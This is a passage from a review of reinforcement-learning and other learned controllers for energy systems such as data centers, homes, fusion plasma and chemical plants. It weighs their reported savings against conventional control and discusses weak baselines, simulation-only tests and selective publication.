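| Google server floor | Fans and water valves | About a day per model | Same program trained on other data | Lowest cost after random exploration | Lazic, Lu and colleagues |
| EXL-50U, plasma position and current | Six voltages | 650 ms in one run | PID in a similar run | Smaller radial error, similar average current error | Guo and colleagues |
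| EXL-50U, vertical position | One voltage | 100 ms in each of seven runs | PID in the preceding 100 ms | Similar error, less voltage | Xing and colleagues |

The percentages in the results column can't be used to rank the controllers, because they are cuts to different totals. A 20 percent cut in fan energy may save less than a 9 percent cut for a whole chiller plant, and a 40 percent cut in one use of steam may save less than either.

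Reviews run into the same difficulty on a larger scale. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* plots the headline savings from its sources. For RL alone, these range from 5 to 12 percent of heating energy in one study to 20 to 70 percent of energy cost in another. Savings vary as much within RL as between RL and other methods, so the review treats its chart as a summary of what the studies claimed. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites savings of 2 to 89 percent for machine learning and 5 to 90 percent for simple heuristics. Differences that large reflect the baselines more than the methods.

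Live tests are also scarce compared with the number of papers. Of the 28 studies of data center control in that review, 18 were tested only in simulation or on recorded workloads, two on a test rig or in the field, and three in a production facility. A single person coded the papers from their abstracts, so the exact counts are uncertain, and resampling puts the simulation-only share between 46 and 82 percent. There is even less evidence from homes, where Mulayim and colleagues found only four earlier peer-reviewed field trials of RL, totaling 43 days of testing. One of those trials, in Tennessee, reported cost savings of 11 to 21 percent, but it compared a real house under learned control with a simulated house under ordinary control, so any error in the simulation directly affects the reported savings.

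### Against good conventional control

If a learned controller outperforms a plant's existing rules, those rules could be improved. Finding out whether learning was the best way to improve them requires a comparison with a carefully designed and tuned conventional controller.

In an early comparison, a 2018 Google study by Lazic, Lu and colleagues reported that its learned controller was more efficient than the PID controllers already in use on the server floor. Those PID controllers might have done better with more tuning.

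The result was closer in the Indiana house, where the difference in energy use between the predictive and learned controllers was not statistically significant. They differed mainly in labor. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new installation would take about four days of setting up instruments for either controller, plus five days of control work for the predictive controller and two for the learned one. The learned controller needed less engineering partly because it fitted its own model and preferences from data, but it fitted them poorly. By the end of the month, its model implied that sunshine cooled the house. It still saved energy, perhaps because it didn't need an accurate model of solar heating to keep the house cool.

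Mulayim and colleagues also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a data-driven predictive controller saved over 50 percent and an RL controller saved 48 percent. Failures there often came from faulty communication between software systems, which would stop either kind of controller.

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, ran a broader comparison, most of it in simulation. They tested four RL algorithms against a classical method on two mechanical and mathematical test systems and a model of an underwater vehicle, then ran controllers on a real miniature drone. The classical method was linear-quadratic integral control (LQI). It takes a linear model of the system and calculates the feedback that minimizes

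J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where x holds the errors and other states, u is the control signal, and the weights Q and R set how much errors and control effort cost. An additional integral term removes any lasting offset from the target.

LQI was competitive with the learned controllers on accuracy, simplicity and reliability in several tests. When the simulation combined limits on the control signal with dynamics missing from the model, LQI became unstable, while all four learned controllers stayed stable and ended close to the target. The drone also flew stably under learned control.

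That is good evidence that a learned controller can cope with some conditions that defeat a simple linear one, but weaker evidence that it beats well-tuned conventional control. Agyei and colleagues used the same weights, Q = 10I and R = 1, for every system to avoid tuning that would favor the classical method, whereas an engineer would normally choose weights for each machine. They also left out model predictive control, which they acknowledge is arguably a stronger baseline when a system must stay within limits. They write that well-tuned model-based methods remain highly competitive on standard tasks, and that the case for RL rests on systems that are hard to model.

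Ruddick's thesis, *How to effectively manage the energy in residential systems* (2026), compares methods for running batteries, heat pumps and car chargers. It includes three simulated cases and one experiment on real equipment. The learned method, TreeC, searches for a small decision tree that people can read, with rules such as "if the sun is shining, charge the battery". In the simulations, TreeC was competitive with predictive control and reinforcement learning.

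TreeC and the predictive controller both did worse on real equipment than in simulation. TreeC's training data hadn't represented real conditions well enough, and the predictive controller's live input data weren't reliable enough. Conventional controllers can therefore also do worse in reality than in simulation, so the Darmstadt result alone can't show that conventional optimization would have done better there. Ruddick also analyzed a representative set of Belgian homes and found that energy management algorithms cut costs, especially in poorly insulated homes and those with solar panels or car chargers. On average, though, the savings did not yet justify the cost and effort of installing them. An industrial plant has far larger energy bills, so that effort would be easier to justify.

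### Learned, but not in control

Some recent industrial systems look like learned controllers but don't meet the definition. In November 2026, Evonik described COMPAS, a system that its subsidiary Evonik Oxeno uses at chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. One of its uses is separating 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules. Plants often use more energy than necessary for this separation to make sure the product is pure enough.

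The engineers built a simulation from physical models and checked it against operating data. They ran it for more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. COMPAS reads live data from the plant, and its dashboard shows operators an efficient way to run the plant, but the operators decide what to do.

COMPAS is learned but doesn't close the loop, so it isn't in the table. It resembles the first version of Google's data center system, whose recommendations operators carried out by hand. Evonik reports about 6 percent less steam for the same output and 8.8 percent lower CO₂ emissions in the first applications, and hopes for savings of 9 to 18 percent in the long term. Its article doesn't give the period or the baseline, or explain why emissions fell by more than steam use. The 6 percent also reflects the operators' judgment, since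 they could ignore advice they thought was poor.

Yokogawa's system at the Fadhili gas plant runs in closed loop. The company introduced it in three phases, each covering more of the process, until it controlled the core of the acid gas removal unit. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) and Oil Review Middle East's *Yokogawa deploys autonomous control AI agents at Aramco facility* both report the savings figures in almost the same words. They repeat one announcement, so they don't independently confirm the figures.

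### Which results reach the public?

Almost all the large and long deployments in the table come from companies that built, sold or own the controller. The data center review similarly found that production evidence came mainly from operators and hardly at all from universities. This is expected, since few universities run industrial plants, but it means that the people best placed to measure a saving often have a reason to prefer a large one.

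Published savings can mislead even when every trial is measured honestly, if only the good results are published. Suppose many plants try a controller that truly saves 5 percent, and short trials measure the saving with a standard error of 8 percentage points. If companies announce only results above 10 percent, about a quarter of the trials would be announced, with an average saving of about 15 percent. Longer trials reduce this bias because their results tend to be closer to the true saving.

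How much of this happens in industrial control is unknown, because unannounced trials leave no public record. According to the data center review, industrial results are systematically under-published. The missing results could include successes that owners keep confidential as well as failures. In the table, the only controller that clearly did worse than its rival was tested in a research factory. That is consistent with selective reporting, but an early design in a three-day academic test is also more likely to fail than a system that a company has decided to announce.

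Luo and colleagues worked for the companies that developed BCOOLER, but their paper gives enough detail for readers to judge the reported savings of 9 and 13 percent. It describes the alternating schedule, the retuned baseline, the limits that BCOOLER broke and the conditions in which the controller did less well. The data center review proposes that every study state at least its baseline, what its energy total includes, and whether the result comes from a simulation or a working facility. Several of the company announcements leave out the first two.

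A plant with a working fallback can already switch between controllers. To measure the savings better, its owner could return to the old rules on one randomly chosen day a week for as long as the learned controller stays in service. This would give up roughly a seventh of the savings, but it would show whether they last through the seasons, and would keep the fallback tested and its operators in practice.
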